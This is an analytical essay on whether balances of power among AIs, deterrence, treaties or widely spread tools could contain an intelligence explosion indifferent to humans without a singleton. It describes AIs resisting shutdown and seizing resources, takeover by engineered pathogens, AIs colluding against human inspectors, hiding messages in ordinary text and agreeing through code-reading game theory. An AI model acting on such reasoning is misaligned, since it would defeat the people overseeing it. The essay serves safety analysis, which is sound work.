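# Can an intelligence explosion indifferent to humans be prevented without a singleton?

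## What a singleton and an intelligence explosion are

Some AI researchers expect that AI systems will soon do most of the work of building better AI systems, and that progress could then become too fast for people to control. If the resulting systems do not care about people, they could cause an irreversible disaster. One answer is to create a single authority, such as a world government or one very capable AI, strong enough to stop any dangerous project anywhere in the world. Many people find both prospects frightening, and others doubt that either will exist in time to help. So they ask whether something weaker would be enough, such as several AIs or states that keep one another in check, or an agreement that covers only AI development.

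### One agency at the top

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, whether internal or external, and can control the main features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach.

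In other respects the definition is loose. A democratic world republic would fit it, as would a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine (one far more capable than any person) if nobody could threaten it or thwart its plans. Bostrom even allows for a singleton with no government. A moral code could create one if it required followers to treat one another better than they treat outsiders. Once enough people followed the code and could tell who else did, outsiders would gain by joining, and eventually everyone would join. The world would then be a singleton if the code were detailed enough to make it act in a coordinated way. A singleton also doesn't have to run people's lives. It could contain many groups with their own aims, as a liberal state does, and a machine singleton might only enforce a few background rules that its inhabitants hardly notice.

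The definition is so broad that it is hard to say which arrangements fall short of it. A treaty that bans a few kinds of AI research, and that its members could quit or defy, is clearly not a singleton. A treaty with inspectors in every country, the power to shut down any data center, and enough force that no state could resist would start to resemble one, even if its drafters hoped to avoid that. It would still lack part of what Bostrom requires, since a body that controls only AI development does not set taxes or borders. But the difference is one of degree, and two people who disagree about whether a singleton is necessary may only disagree about how much control makes something a singleton.

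In Bostrom's account, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, in which parties acting independently produce a result that is bad for all of them. Arms races are the clearest example. They can end in enormous destruction or even extinction, and they are expensive even when no war follows. A race to colonize space could use up resources that everyone might have shared, as a model by the economist Robin Hanson predicts for a world without a singleton. One state or small group could also gain a decisive lead in some technology, such as superintelligence, and use it to harm or dispossess everyone else. The winner might then form a singleton of its own, but Bostrom's point is that one created beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly. Bostrom also includes evolutionary pressures that might lead a competitive world to a terrible outcome.

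Bostrom himself raises the main objection to a singleton, which is that if it goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad. A world of many states has ways to limit the damage when one of them fails. Competitors overtake it, some of its people emigrate, technology filters in from abroad, and its neighbors' success gives reformers a model. Sometimes other states intervene. None of this would operate against a bad singleton, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever. A singleton could also be the threat people wanted protection from. LessWrong's *Singleton*, a wiki page on an online forum about reasoning and AI, points out that a singleton could be an unfriendly AI or a friendly one that prevents further unfriendly ones.

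Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. He also warned that trying to create one by force could be harmful and dangerous when opponents have real power. People who prefer something weaker than a singleton therefore need to show only that it can deal with an intelligence explosion indifferent to humans, not that a singleton is impossible or always bad.

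### How an intelligence explosion would work

The idea of runaway machine improvement goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
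3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Later writers have worried more about whether the machine would be that docile.

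The step from 3 to 4 is the weak one. A machine may be able to design a better successor, but each further improvement may be harder than the last, so the gains shrink. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) treats this as an empirical question. It focuses on software because developers can put improved AI systems back to work on research almost immediately, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. Better software lets the same computers run more automated researchers and makes those researchers more capable, and they then produce better software.

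Whether the loop speeds up depends on a quantity that economists write as *r*, the returns to research effort. Roughly, *r* counts how many times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort behind it doubles. Suppose AI does all the research and the stock of computers stays fixed:

- If *r* = 1, a doubling of total effort doubles the automated workforce. The next doubling takes twice as much work, but there are twice as many workers, so it takes the same time as before and progress continues at a steady rate.
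- If *r* = 2, the workforce quadruples. The next doubling takes half as long, the one after that half as long again, and progress accelerates.
- If *r* = ½, the workforce grows by a factor of only about 1.4. Each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before, and progress fades.

Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research, which would mean acceleration, though they stress that the data are limited. They also list obstacles that could slow the loop even if *r* is above one. Researchers need computing power for experiments and data for training, some tasks may resist automation, and a large training run can take three months or more. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, the futurist Ramez Naam also expects very rapid progress, but he estimates from the available evidence that the loop would have to be five to ten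 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone accelerate. Naam allows that he could be wrong, and Chan and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and mixed. It seems reasonable to treat an explosion as a serious possibility but not a settled forecast.

As of late 2026, AI does a large share of AI research, but people still direct it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code that staff merged as of May, while people still chose which problems to work on. At OpenAI, AI agents working alone completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours by October, up from 23% in March, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). AI has been weaker at inventing methods than at carrying out tasks. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to discover a training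 technique as good as one that human researchers had published and the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. Even so, The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) that the evaluator METR attributed most of a near doubling in Anthropic's rate of progress to AI.

### Why indifference is enough for harm

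An intelligence explosion would be dangerous even if the AI it produced were indifferent to humans rather than hateful. An indifferent AI's goals would give no weight to human interests, so it would harm people when they were in the way or had something it could use. The case for taking this danger seriously rests on two ideas that Bostrom (2012) set out together in *The Superintelligent Will*.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A brilliant system could have no aim except to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate the digits of pi forever. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a very intelligent system would not necessarily work out what is right and then do it. Even if there are moral facts that move anyone who fully understands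 them, a system could have all of this skill and lack whatever it takes to understand them.

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible, not how likely developers are to build an indifferent AI. Someone who thinks present training methods reliably produce concern for people can therefore accept it. But Bostrom adds that an AI that values only the digits of pi is probably easier to build than one that values human welfare.

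The other idea, which Bostrom calls instrumental convergence, is that AIs with very different goals would benefit from the same intermediate steps. Whatever an AI is trying to achieve, it will usually achieve more if it survives, keeps its goals, becomes more intelligent, and acquires better technology and more resources, since matter and energy are useful for almost anything. Even a small goal may have no natural stopping point. An AI built to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep using resources to recheck the count, as long as it had no better use for those resources. Bostrom notes that people matter to such a system as possible threats and as physical resources.

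This also makes good behavior hard to interpret. An AI whose goal is to compute digits of pi might cooperate with people for as long as cooperation yields the most digits. If it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity, its behavior would change at once without any change in its goal. Omohundro (2008) argued that, without special precautions, even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. No one would have to program these behaviors in, because they follow from pursuing a goal.

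Indifference and the explosion are also connected. Bostrom argues that an AI with open-ended goals and a chance to become the first superintelligence has a very strong reason to improve its own mind, since being first might let it shape the whole future to suit those goals.

Bostrom's clearest examples of this concern a superintelligence with no serious rival. If a superintelligence may face others of similar power, he writes, strategic considerations complicate its choices in ways that nobody fully understands yet. Seizing everything within reach is a poor plan if it starts a war with an equal. People who hope a balance among AIs could make a singleton unnecessary can fairly point to this gap in the argument, since rivals might give even an indifferent AI reasons for restraint. But those reasons would apply to parties that can hit back, and humans may not be among them.

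### The arrangements on offer

A partial arrangement is any order short of a singleton that people propose for containing the danger. The main candidates have different aims.

| Arrangement | How it would work | Danger its supporters want to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Rival AIs in balance | Several AIs of similar strength watch and limit one another | One AI, or the people who control it, taking over |
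| Blocs that deter each other | Each state or alliance threatens to punish or disrupt a rival's attempt to pull far ahead | A rival bloc turning a lead in AI into lasting dominance |
| A treaty on AI development only | States slow or cap automated AI research and verify compliance, but keep their independence in everything else | The explosion itself, or one too fast for safety work to keep up |
| Widely spread tools | Many people, companies and governments have capable AI of their own | A few actors holding all the power, with everyone else defenseless |

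Chan and colleagues urge governments to consider versions of two of these. They suggest that states prepare tools to verify future agreements that pace AI progress, and clarify whether and how they would deter others from scaling up automated AI research. They are more tentative about spreading AI capabilities, which they say could help preserve checks on power. They also argue that the ways in which countries, firms and public institutions now restrain one another would fail if one of them became far more capable than the rest, which is a reason to worry about any arrangement that depends on rough equality. An explosion could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and a rival that feared this might strike early.

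The arrangements can support one another, as when the threat of retaliation deters violations of a treaty. They can also conflict. Spreading powerful tools widely could make a treaty's limit on development much harder to enforce, because inspectors would have to find and watch every additional company or group that can do frontier AI research.

### Three separate questions

People arguing about these arrangements often conflate three questions: whether an arrangement prevents an intelligence explosion, whether it prevents a single winner, and whether it protects people. A single winner is an AI, company or state with a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that it could take lasting control of the world if it chose to.

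Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. Suppose five developers automate their research and stay level throughout an intelligence explosion. No single winner emerges, but if all five AIs are indifferent to humans, people may fare no better than they would under one. Or suppose a treaty keeps AI research very slow, and a state that was already ahead conquers the others with its existing weapons. That state becomes the single winner without an intelligence explosion. A single winner could also protect people, if it were a well-run democratic world republic or an aligned AI, meaning one whose goals and conduct match what the people it serves want.

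Chan and colleagues similarly distinguish three ways an explosion could raise AI risks: capabilities could outpace society's ability to adapt, people could lose control of AI systems, and checks on power could erode. A treaty on development mostly addresses the pace of development. Deterrence, a balance of rival AIs and widely spread tools mostly help preserve checks on power. None of them directly gives people control over AI systems. A treaty could give researchers time to learn how to build aligned AI, but they would still have to succeed. A balance among AIs would protect people only if at least some of the AIs cared about them or had a lasting reason to keep them safe.

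## The case that many AIs are safer than one

Much of the support for having many AIs comes from fear of whoever would control the only one. Clark (2023), in *Import AI 351*, describes Twitter polls by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. In all nine, most respondents would rather delay highly advanced AI by a decade than let one group monopolize it, whether that group was a company, a government or an international body. Clark calls the polls extremely unscientific, and a preference is not evidence of safety. But many people who dislike a monopoly go on to argue that if many developers build AIs and none gets far ahead, a balance of power could survive even among superintelligent systems, which would be safer.

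The theory makes four claims: that concentrated power has a terrible record, that a world of many AIs has no single point of failure, that defenders would be as well equipped as attackers, and that AIs could inspect one another faster than people can. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the rest, so each should be judged separately.

### The record of concentrated power

Ramez Naam, who doubts that an intelligence explosion would sustain itself, is also a prominent advocate of "plural AI," or broad access to many capable models. In *Plural AI*, Naam (2026) calls concentration of power the greatest risk. He was born in Egypt under a dictatorship, and his father learned how much the government had lied only after moving to America and reading uncensored books. Naam groups AI with the printing press, the internet and the mobile phone rather than with nuclear weapons. He often cites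 Pope Alexander VI, who warned in 1501 that printing could spread serious evils and concluded that the Church had to keep full control of the presses. Naam thinks the Pope was right to fear printing only for the Church's sake.

Naam expects accidents, malicious use and unintended side effects in a world with many AIs, as with earlier technologies. He thinks these harms are worth accepting because over-concentrated power caused some of the greatest catastrophes of the last century, whereas the fear of runaway AI comes largely from thought experiments. So he places the burden of proof on anyone who says AI is too dangerous for many people to have.

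David Brin, a science fiction writer and physicist, argues in WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* that only accountability has ever restrained powerful people, and that societies got it by making members of the elite compete under rules. Lawyers, companies and scientists, for example, expose their rivals' weak points. Brin (2026) repeats that this is the only method that ever tamed human predators, and he wants to apply it to AIs.

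*Welcome New Players*, a chapter of Foresight Institute's book *Gaming the Future*, uses the United States Constitution as its model. The framers gave each official as little power as the job required and set institutions against one another. This made government slower, which they accepted because they cared more about avoiding tyranny than about governing as well as possible. Foresight, a nonprofit that funds work on new technologies, thinks designers of a world with advanced AI should have the same priority.

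Foresight also makes an argument against singletons that doesn't depend on how they would behave. A nuclear-armed state might strike preemptively if it believed a rival would soon have an AI able to take over the world, even if such an AI was impossible. An attempt to create a benevolent singleton could therefore start a catastrophic war before the singleton existed.

The historical record is weaker evidence about AIs than about people. A would-be dictator has to recruit officials and soldiers, which takes time and gives opponents a chance to notice. An AI might instead run copies of itself on any computers it could reach, and the copies might need little persuasion. The institutions that Brin and Foresight admire also grew up among people who depended on one another's work. One reader objected to Naam on different grounds, comparing a diversity of AIs to a diversity of nuclear, biological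 and chemical weapons. History gives good reason to fear a human group with a monopoly on AI, but much less guidance on whether twenty AIs indifferent to people would be safer than one.

### No single point of failure

If everyone depends on one AI, a single serious flaw endangers everyone. Naam's interviewers stress that with many models in use, no one model's blind spot or security hole could compromise a whole society. Naam thinks several companies competing with closed models would be far less risky than one laboratory. He sees open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as a further protection against monopoly.

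Beren (2026) also argues, in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, that the developers of a singleton would have to align it correctly on the first attempt. With many AIs of similar power, developers could learn from the first one's faults and align the second and third better, and these later AIs would probably overtake the first anyway. Beren's example is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Alignment researchers in 2015 would almost certainly have failed to find a method for aligning it without seeing it or its predecessors. After a few years of trial and error on earlier systems, developers had methods that worked reasonably well.

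This supports gradual development at least as much as it supports plurality. A single company could also build a series of AIs and learn from each, as long as none of them could take over. People get a second chance only if they survive the first failure, and having several developers doesn't guarantee that.

Beren argues that if defense is at least about as easy as attack, and a high enough proportion of AIs are aligned, the aligned ones could contain a rogue AI and shut it down, much as societies live with a minority of criminals. But if attack is much easier, one misaligned AI could do immense damage or take over. Beren also takes seriously the worry that competition would gradually push even well-aligned AIs away from human interests.

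### The ten percent thought experiment

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare a world with a single superintelligence that has defeated all the others to a world with a large population of superintelligences that compete and cooperate. Suppose that each new AI has a ten percent chance of being aligned with humanity. In the first world, there is a ten percent chance that the winner is aligned. In the second, about ten percent of the AIs are aligned, and people have those AIs as advocates.

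Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people would probably do better in a world with many AIs than in a world with one. People might survive even if most of the AIs weren't aligned, as long as a "critical mass" was. With fewer aligned AIs, people might still be useful members of a coalition, as small states sometimes are in international politics.

Suppose each of 20 AIs independently has a 10 percent chance of being aligned. The probability that all 20 are misaligned is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent, so the probability that at least one is aligned is about 88 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single AI.

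But independence is a strong assumption, because developers use similar training methods and overlapping data, and some build their AIs on the same underlying model. If any flaw in one of the 20 AIs is present in all of them, then either all are aligned or none are, and the probability that at least one is aligned stays at 10 percent. If the AIs are equally likely to be fully independent or fully alike, the probability is 49 percent. Twenty copies of one model give hardly more protection than one copy, so anyone relying on this argument should want AIs that differ in design and training, which is harder to arrange than a large number of AIs.

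The other assumption is about how many aligned AIs people need to be safe. The table gives the probability that people are safe with 20 independent AIs, for two values of the chance that each AI is aligned.

| Aligned AIs needed to keep people safe | Each AI has a 10% chance | Each AI has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 20 | 88% | Almost 100% |
| At least 3 of 20 | 32% | Almost 100% |
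| At least 5 of 20 | 4% | Almost 100% |
| All 20 | Almost 0% | 12% |

With a single AI, the probability would be 10 percent in the first case and 90 percent in the second. Building many AIs therefore helps a great deal if one aligned AI can protect everyone. But if one indifferent AI can ruin everyone, all 20 must be aligned, and building 20 independent AIs instead of one would cut the chance of safety from 90 percent to 12 percent. Similarity among the AIs would then be an advantage, because a design that worked in one AI would work in all of them.

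Between these extremes, the result depends on whether the share of AIs that developers manage to align reaches the critical mass. In a very large population where each AI's chance of being aligned is independent of the others', that share would be close to ten percent. People would almost certainly be safe if they needed five percent of the AIs on their side, and almost certainly not if they needed 20 percent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein appeal to the law of large numbers in describing the second world, but under that law, having many AIs only makes the outcome more predictable. It makes the outcome better only if ten percent is enough.

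They acknowledge that people could also die as bystanders in a long war among AIs, and that if such wars were likely enough, it might be safer to gamble once on a single AI. They call their preference for many AIs tentative, and most of their paper is about a separate question, whether the first AI could attack before its rivals had built a defense.

### Whether defenders could keep up

Whether one hostile AI could ruin everyone depends heavily on the defenses it would face. *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) argues that the AI 2027 scenario, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, underestimates those defenses. In the scenario's worse ending, the leading AI secretly infects almost everyone with engineered diseases in 2030 and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Buterin objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defenses barely improve,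 even though people in the same scenario can cure cancer and aging by 2029. If the strongest AI could cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest could put sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings.

Buterin guesses that cleaner indoor air could cut the number of people each infected person infects to a quarter, that tests allowing infected people to isolate at once could cut it to a third of what remained, and that modest improvements to the immune system could divide it by another 1.5. Together these would reduce transmission by a factor of 18, enough to stop even measles from spreading, since one person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. These figures are rough, and an AI might design a pathogen more contagious than measles. But they show how several ordinary measures could together greatly reduce transmission.

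Buterin makes similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. An attacker with the only superhuman tool for finding software flaws would find many of them, but software developers with the same tool could fix the flaws before release. Naam also expects defense to win in the long run, but he thinks attacks will get worse in the near term because attackers adapt faster. To counter persuasion, Buterin wants people to have AIs that are loyal to them and can spot manipulation, even if those AIs are slightly less capable than the manipulator.

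The AI researcher Yann LeCun holds a similar view. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to reconstruct the reasoning of guests on a popular podcast. In its reconstruction, LeCun argues that personal assistants would work like spam filters against persuasive AIs, that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies, and that breakthroughs in AI spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. The paper compares this with the reasoning of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. The two agree about what AI can do now and that human extinction would be unacceptable. They disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure, since Yampolskiy thinks a single failure could be final.

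Buterin doesn't promise that people would win. He says that a full-scale biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous, and that his measures against disease would not stop killer drones the size of mosquitoes. His hope is that a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already had a powerful position and therefore something to lose. He also sets three conditions:

- Local authorities, human or AI, must run physical security, and the leading AI must not control them all.
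- The leading AI must be unable to disable everyone's defenses at once by hacking.
- It must not control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to build defenses.

These conditions are hard to meet. In the scenario Buterin criticizes, the most capable AIs are on the same side, and people would rely on those AIs to design the vaccines, filters and secure software. AIs planning a takeover could do that work badly or not at all. So defenders need AI that is close to the frontier and actually working for them.

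Wide distribution of AI may become harder to achieve. *All Watched Over* (2026) is more pessimistic than Naam about where the technology is heading. It describes AI systems that are growing larger and moving into bigger data centers, unlike the computers of the 1970s, which became smaller and more widely distributed. The United States is also falling behind on open-weight models, and closed models face increasing restrictions.

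Buterin wants to spread defensive technology deliberately. He would "armor the sheep" more and hunt the wolves less, because a powerful AI could take over a central surveillance system and turn it against the people it was meant to protect. But he also wants to slow down superintelligent AI, preferably through a treaty on the most advanced hardware. Naam is more suspicious of controls, and says that proposed solutions to misuse can lead to totalitarianism or concentrated power. So not all supporters of plurality see it as a substitute for limits on development.

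### AIs that inspect AIs

Even well-defended people would need to know which AIs were dangerous. Brin argues in WIRED that people will soon be too slow to catch an AI that lies or cheats, so other AIs will have to do it. He proposes that each advanced AI be a distinct individual with a registered identity, anchored in particular computer hardware. The AIs would be roughly equal in strength. Those that exposed another's misconduct would earn rewards such as extra memory or processing power, and people and AIs would refuse to do business with any AI that couldn't prove its identity.

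The plan depends on AIs having separate identities. If an AI can divide and copy itself freely, punishing one copy achieves little, and two apparent rivals may be the same system. Brin admits that a clever AI could forge a simple identity code, so he wants identities tied to something physical. The scheme is attractive because the inspectors would become smarter along with the AIs they inspect, so it might keep working after human regulators could no longer follow what the AIs were doing.

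Naam likewise wants AI developers to use one another's AIs to check their models. Craig Kaplan, who builds systems that combine the judgments of many people or AIs, expects far more from this kind of checking. As Shapira reports in *“Superintelligence.com” Founder’s Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%*, Kaplan puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10 percent and believes networks of AIs checking one another's work could reduce it to less than one in ten thousand. Shapira and Kaplan debated whether peaceful AIs could survive next to one that wanted to conquer the universe. This is a problem for any plan based on inspection, because discovering that an AI is preparing for conquest helps only if somebody can then stop it.

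The inspectors also have to be willing to report what they find. Foresight Institute describes an experiment in which researchers gave an AI bad inside news about Microsoft and told it not to disclose this, but allowed it to talk about the weather. When asked for investment advice, it wrote about clouds on the horizon. People didn't understand this, but a second AI recovered the hidden information and used it to choose an investment. Foresight hopes that AIs able to read and verify one another's code could keep agreements that people can't, but recognizes that they might also use this ability to cooperate against people. K. Eric Drexler, who proposed in the 1980s that AI systems could control other AI systems, has since argued that careful design can make such collusion difficult.

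Foresight's most ambitious claim is that people would not need to worry about AIs' goals in a world of voluntary cooperation among many parties. An AI that wanted more resources could get them only by offering something in return. This would avoid the very hard problem of giving a superintelligence the right values. But Foresight concedes that an AI's desire for resources becomes a problem again once it can take things by force. Someone would have to protect both humans and AIs by enforcing the rule against force, whether through law, trade or military strength. Brin ends his essay by saying he doesn't know whether his plan will work, but thinks nothing else can.

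### Whether rivalry would give early warnings

Rivalry among AIs might protect people even if none of the AIs cared about them, by making it risky for an AI to wait. In many takeover stories, an AI hides its intentions, gathers resources for years and attacks only when it is almost sure to win. One argument from online discussions of AI risk is that no AI with many rivals could safely wait that long, because every rival with incompatible goals is a threat to it. Its own developer's next version is also a threat, because that version may have slightly different goals and will probably replace it.

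In a simple model, an AI starts with a 1 percent chance of defeating humanity, and this chance doubles every year. If it succeeds, it must then fight the other AIs, and each AI is equally likely to win. Its overall chance of success is therefore its chance of defeating humanity divided by the number of AIs.

- Suppose the number of AIs grows by half each year. After six years the AI has a 64 percent chance of defeating humanity, and there are about 11 AIs for every one at the start. Its overall chance has risen more than fivefold, so it should wait.
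- Suppose the number triples each year. After one year the AI's chance of defeating humanity is 2 percent, but it has three times as many competitors, so its overall chance has fallen by a third. It should attack immediately, even though it will almost certainly fail.

In the second case, the weakest AIs have the most reason to gamble, and people might see a series of failed attacks. AIs might also inform on one another to win human trust, or join forces with people against whichever AI is closest to winning. All of this depends on their goals being incompatible. If they could agree to divide the world among themselves, they would have much less reason to hurry.

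Failed attacks would give people plenty of warning before a successful one only if most of the attackers were incompetent. If each attack had a 1 percent chance of success, there would be an even chance of at least 69 failures before the first success. If each had a 20 percent chance, the first success would come within three attempts about half the time, and one time in five the first attack would succeed without any warning.

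The failures would also come from weak AIs that are falling behind, because in the model these attack early while strong AIs that are improving quickly wait. A run of clumsy attacks would therefore be poor evidence about the most dangerous AI, which could meanwhile study what went wrong. That AI might even provoke a rival into a limited attack so that people would restrict new AIs and leave the existing ones in place. Buterin's partial defenses also would not deter an AI that expects to lose everything by waiting.

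People would then need time to respond. In November 2026, after a report by METR on how fast AI was speeding up AI research, some forecasts became very short. The commentator Zvi, in *AI #194*, reported that Kokotajlo's baseline scenario had an intelligence explosion in 2027, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a material risk of AI takeover within six to 12 months. Zvi thought people had revised their forecasts too far, and advised readers to prepare also for a world that still looked mostly normal in 2029. If the short forecasts are right, governments would have only months to notice a failed attack, agree on what it meant and act. Brin compares the speed of human institutions to that of a sloth or a snail. With several more years, early failures could do much more good, but it would still be unwise to plan around them, because nobody can choose when they happen and some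 might kill thousands of people.

### What would change Naam's mind

Asked what evidence would change his preference for many AIs, Naam said he would need to believe that "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk." This is the right condition, as it corresponds to the last row of the table, where a single indifferent AI can ruin everyone and each additional AI adds to the danger. Naam and his opponents seem to disagree more about whether that belief is true than about what would follow from it.

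The difficulty is that Naam asks for extremely strong evidence and doesn't count hypotheticals. Tests could show that an AI can carry out some of the steps toward a catastrophe, but a skeptic could always doubt that it would manage the rest. Meanwhile, developers would be releasing more capable open-weight models, which they can't recall once people have downloaded them. By the time the evidence was strong enough to persuade Naam, it might be too late to go back to having only a few AIs.

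## The case that several indifferent AIs are as dangerous as one

Naam would change his mind if he believed that an AI could pose a serious extinction risk by itself. Some critics of plurality would call that condition too narrow, because several AIs might defeat humanity together even if none could do it alone, and AIs that are indifferent to people would not object on people's behalf.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that it may not matter how many companies and governments own AIs. Using a forecast in which AI reaches human-level skill around 2036, he estimates that the computers that trained the first such AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. The copies would equal 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population, and they could earn money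 to rent more computers. Karnofsky argues that if AIs have different goals from people and are willing to coordinate, a balance of power among their owners doesn't help, because the important comparison is between all the AIs and all the people. He assumes this coordination to show what would follow from it, but it is harder to explain why AIs with different goals would coordinate.

### Many AIs, none of them on people's side

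In *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website that supplements their 2025 book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that a thousand AIs are no better than one if all thousand care about slightly different strange things. For people to be safer with many AIs, in their view, at least some of the AIs would have to want people to flourish, and keep wanting it after they became powerful enough to arrange the world in some other way that suited them better.

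Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagined that each AI had a ten percent chance of being aligned. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that if people knew how to make one in ten AIs good, they could build a great many, and the good ones might strike a deal that gave people a tenth of the universe. But they reject the ten percent figure because developers train modern AIs instead of designing their goals, and they think just the right kind of concern for people is far too narrow a target to hit that often.

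They concede more here than they may intend. If one good AI in ten could win people a tenth of the universe, one in a thousand might win a thousandth, which is still vastly more than the Earth. So their conclusion holds only if the chance of making a good AI is almost zero, not just low, or if small minorities of AIs get nothing when the others bargain.

### Playing the AIs off against each other

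Even if none of the AIs is good, supporters of a balance of power can reply that AIs indifferent to people will usually be indifferent to one another too. If one AI's goal is to make paperclips and another's is to make staples, neither has any loyalty to the other. Developers could reward AIs for informing on each other, as Brin proposes. People would also act first, so they could choose which AIs to build and how they interact.

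Yudkowsky rejected this idea in a list of what he calls AGI lethalities. Peter McCluskey, who answered points 34 and 35 of the list on his blog Bayesian Investor, summarizes them as saying that many equally capable AIs with different goals would not save people, partly because such AIs could cooperate well enough to function as one. A version of the argument that is common in online discussions runs roughly as follows:

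1. People hold things that all the AIs want, such as computers, energy and land.
2. The AIs could take these things if enough of them acted together.
3. An AI that joins the plot gets a share of everything. An AI that informs on the plot gets whatever people pay it.
4. People are unlikely to offer a large share of the whole future, and an AI might doubt that they would or could deliver it.
5. So each AI expects more from the plot, even if it would be happy to see its partners destroyed.

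The comparison in steps 3 to 5 depends on the number of AIs. Suppose they would divide everything equally if the plot succeeded and get nothing if it failed. If the chance of success is 80 percent, joining is worth 40 percent of everything to each of two AIs, but only 4 percent to each of 20. A smaller bribe should therefore be enough to recruit an informer when there are many AIs, and people might need only one informer. Four percent of the future is still an enormous bribe, but people would be better off giving that up than losing everything.

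The other AIs could bid for the informer's silence, and they would have some advantages over people. AIs could exchange thousands of offers in the time people take to make one. An AI that received an offer from people could use it to get a better one from its rivals, and people might never learn that the negotiation had happened. People might also fail to recognize an honest informer. If several superintelligent AIs accused one another of treachery, each with a technical argument that no person could follow, people would have to guess which to believe.

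Banning communication might not stop AIs from conspiring, because they could hide messages in ordinary text or code. Some writers think AIs might not need messages at all. Two excellent reasoners facing the same problem should tend to reach the same answer, so each could treat its own decision as evidence of what the other would decide. If both saw that they would do better by conspiring, both might conspire without discussing it. This is much more speculative than hidden messages, because it assumes that very capable AIs would reason in nearly the same way despite their different origins, and that each would know this about the other.

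### Agreements written in code

AIs that can read one another's code might also be able to make agreements that people can't. Game theorists study this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. With the usual numbers, a player scores:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
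| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

Defecting scores more whatever the other player does, so two self-interested players both defect and get 1 each, although they could have got 3 each by cooperating.

Now suppose each player submits a computer program that reads the other's program before choosing. One possible program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, each scores 3. A player who switched to any other program would face defection and score at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Game theorists call such a pair of programs a program equilibrium. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld et al., 2022) traces this program through four works published between 1984 and 2004.

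The program is so fragile that it would defect against a copy of itself that differed only by an irrelevant comment in the code, as Critch notes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). Two AIs from different companies would therefore never cooperate this way. Bárász and colleagues solved this problem in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) with programs that look for mathematical proofs about each other. These programs can cooperate with programs written quite differently, and they never cooperate with one that defects.

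One program of this kind cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It is not obvious what two copies would do, since each seems to be waiting for the other. In fact they cooperate, for the following reason:

1. Let S be the statement that both programs cooperate.
2. If there is a proof of S, both programs will find it and cooperate, so S will be true. Anyone can establish this by reading the code.
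3. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, says that if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true," it can prove S.
4. So there is a proof of S. Both programs find it and cooperate.

Real programs can't search through proofs forever, but Critch showed that the reasoning still works if the limit on proof length is large enough. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) have since used a computer to check proofs of this kind in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. They also point out that "cooperation" in the game can represent collusion. If people ask two AIs to report on each other and each is tempted to do so, mutual cooperation means that both keep quiet.

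### Merging into one successor

An even simpler arrangement would be for the AIs to merge. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, starts with two companies that want to work together. If they trade, they have to bargain, enforce contracts, and cope with each knowing things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems but creates others, because managers and employees still have their own interests. AIs might avoid both sets of problems by building a third AI whose goal is a weighted average of theirs, then giving it all their information and property.

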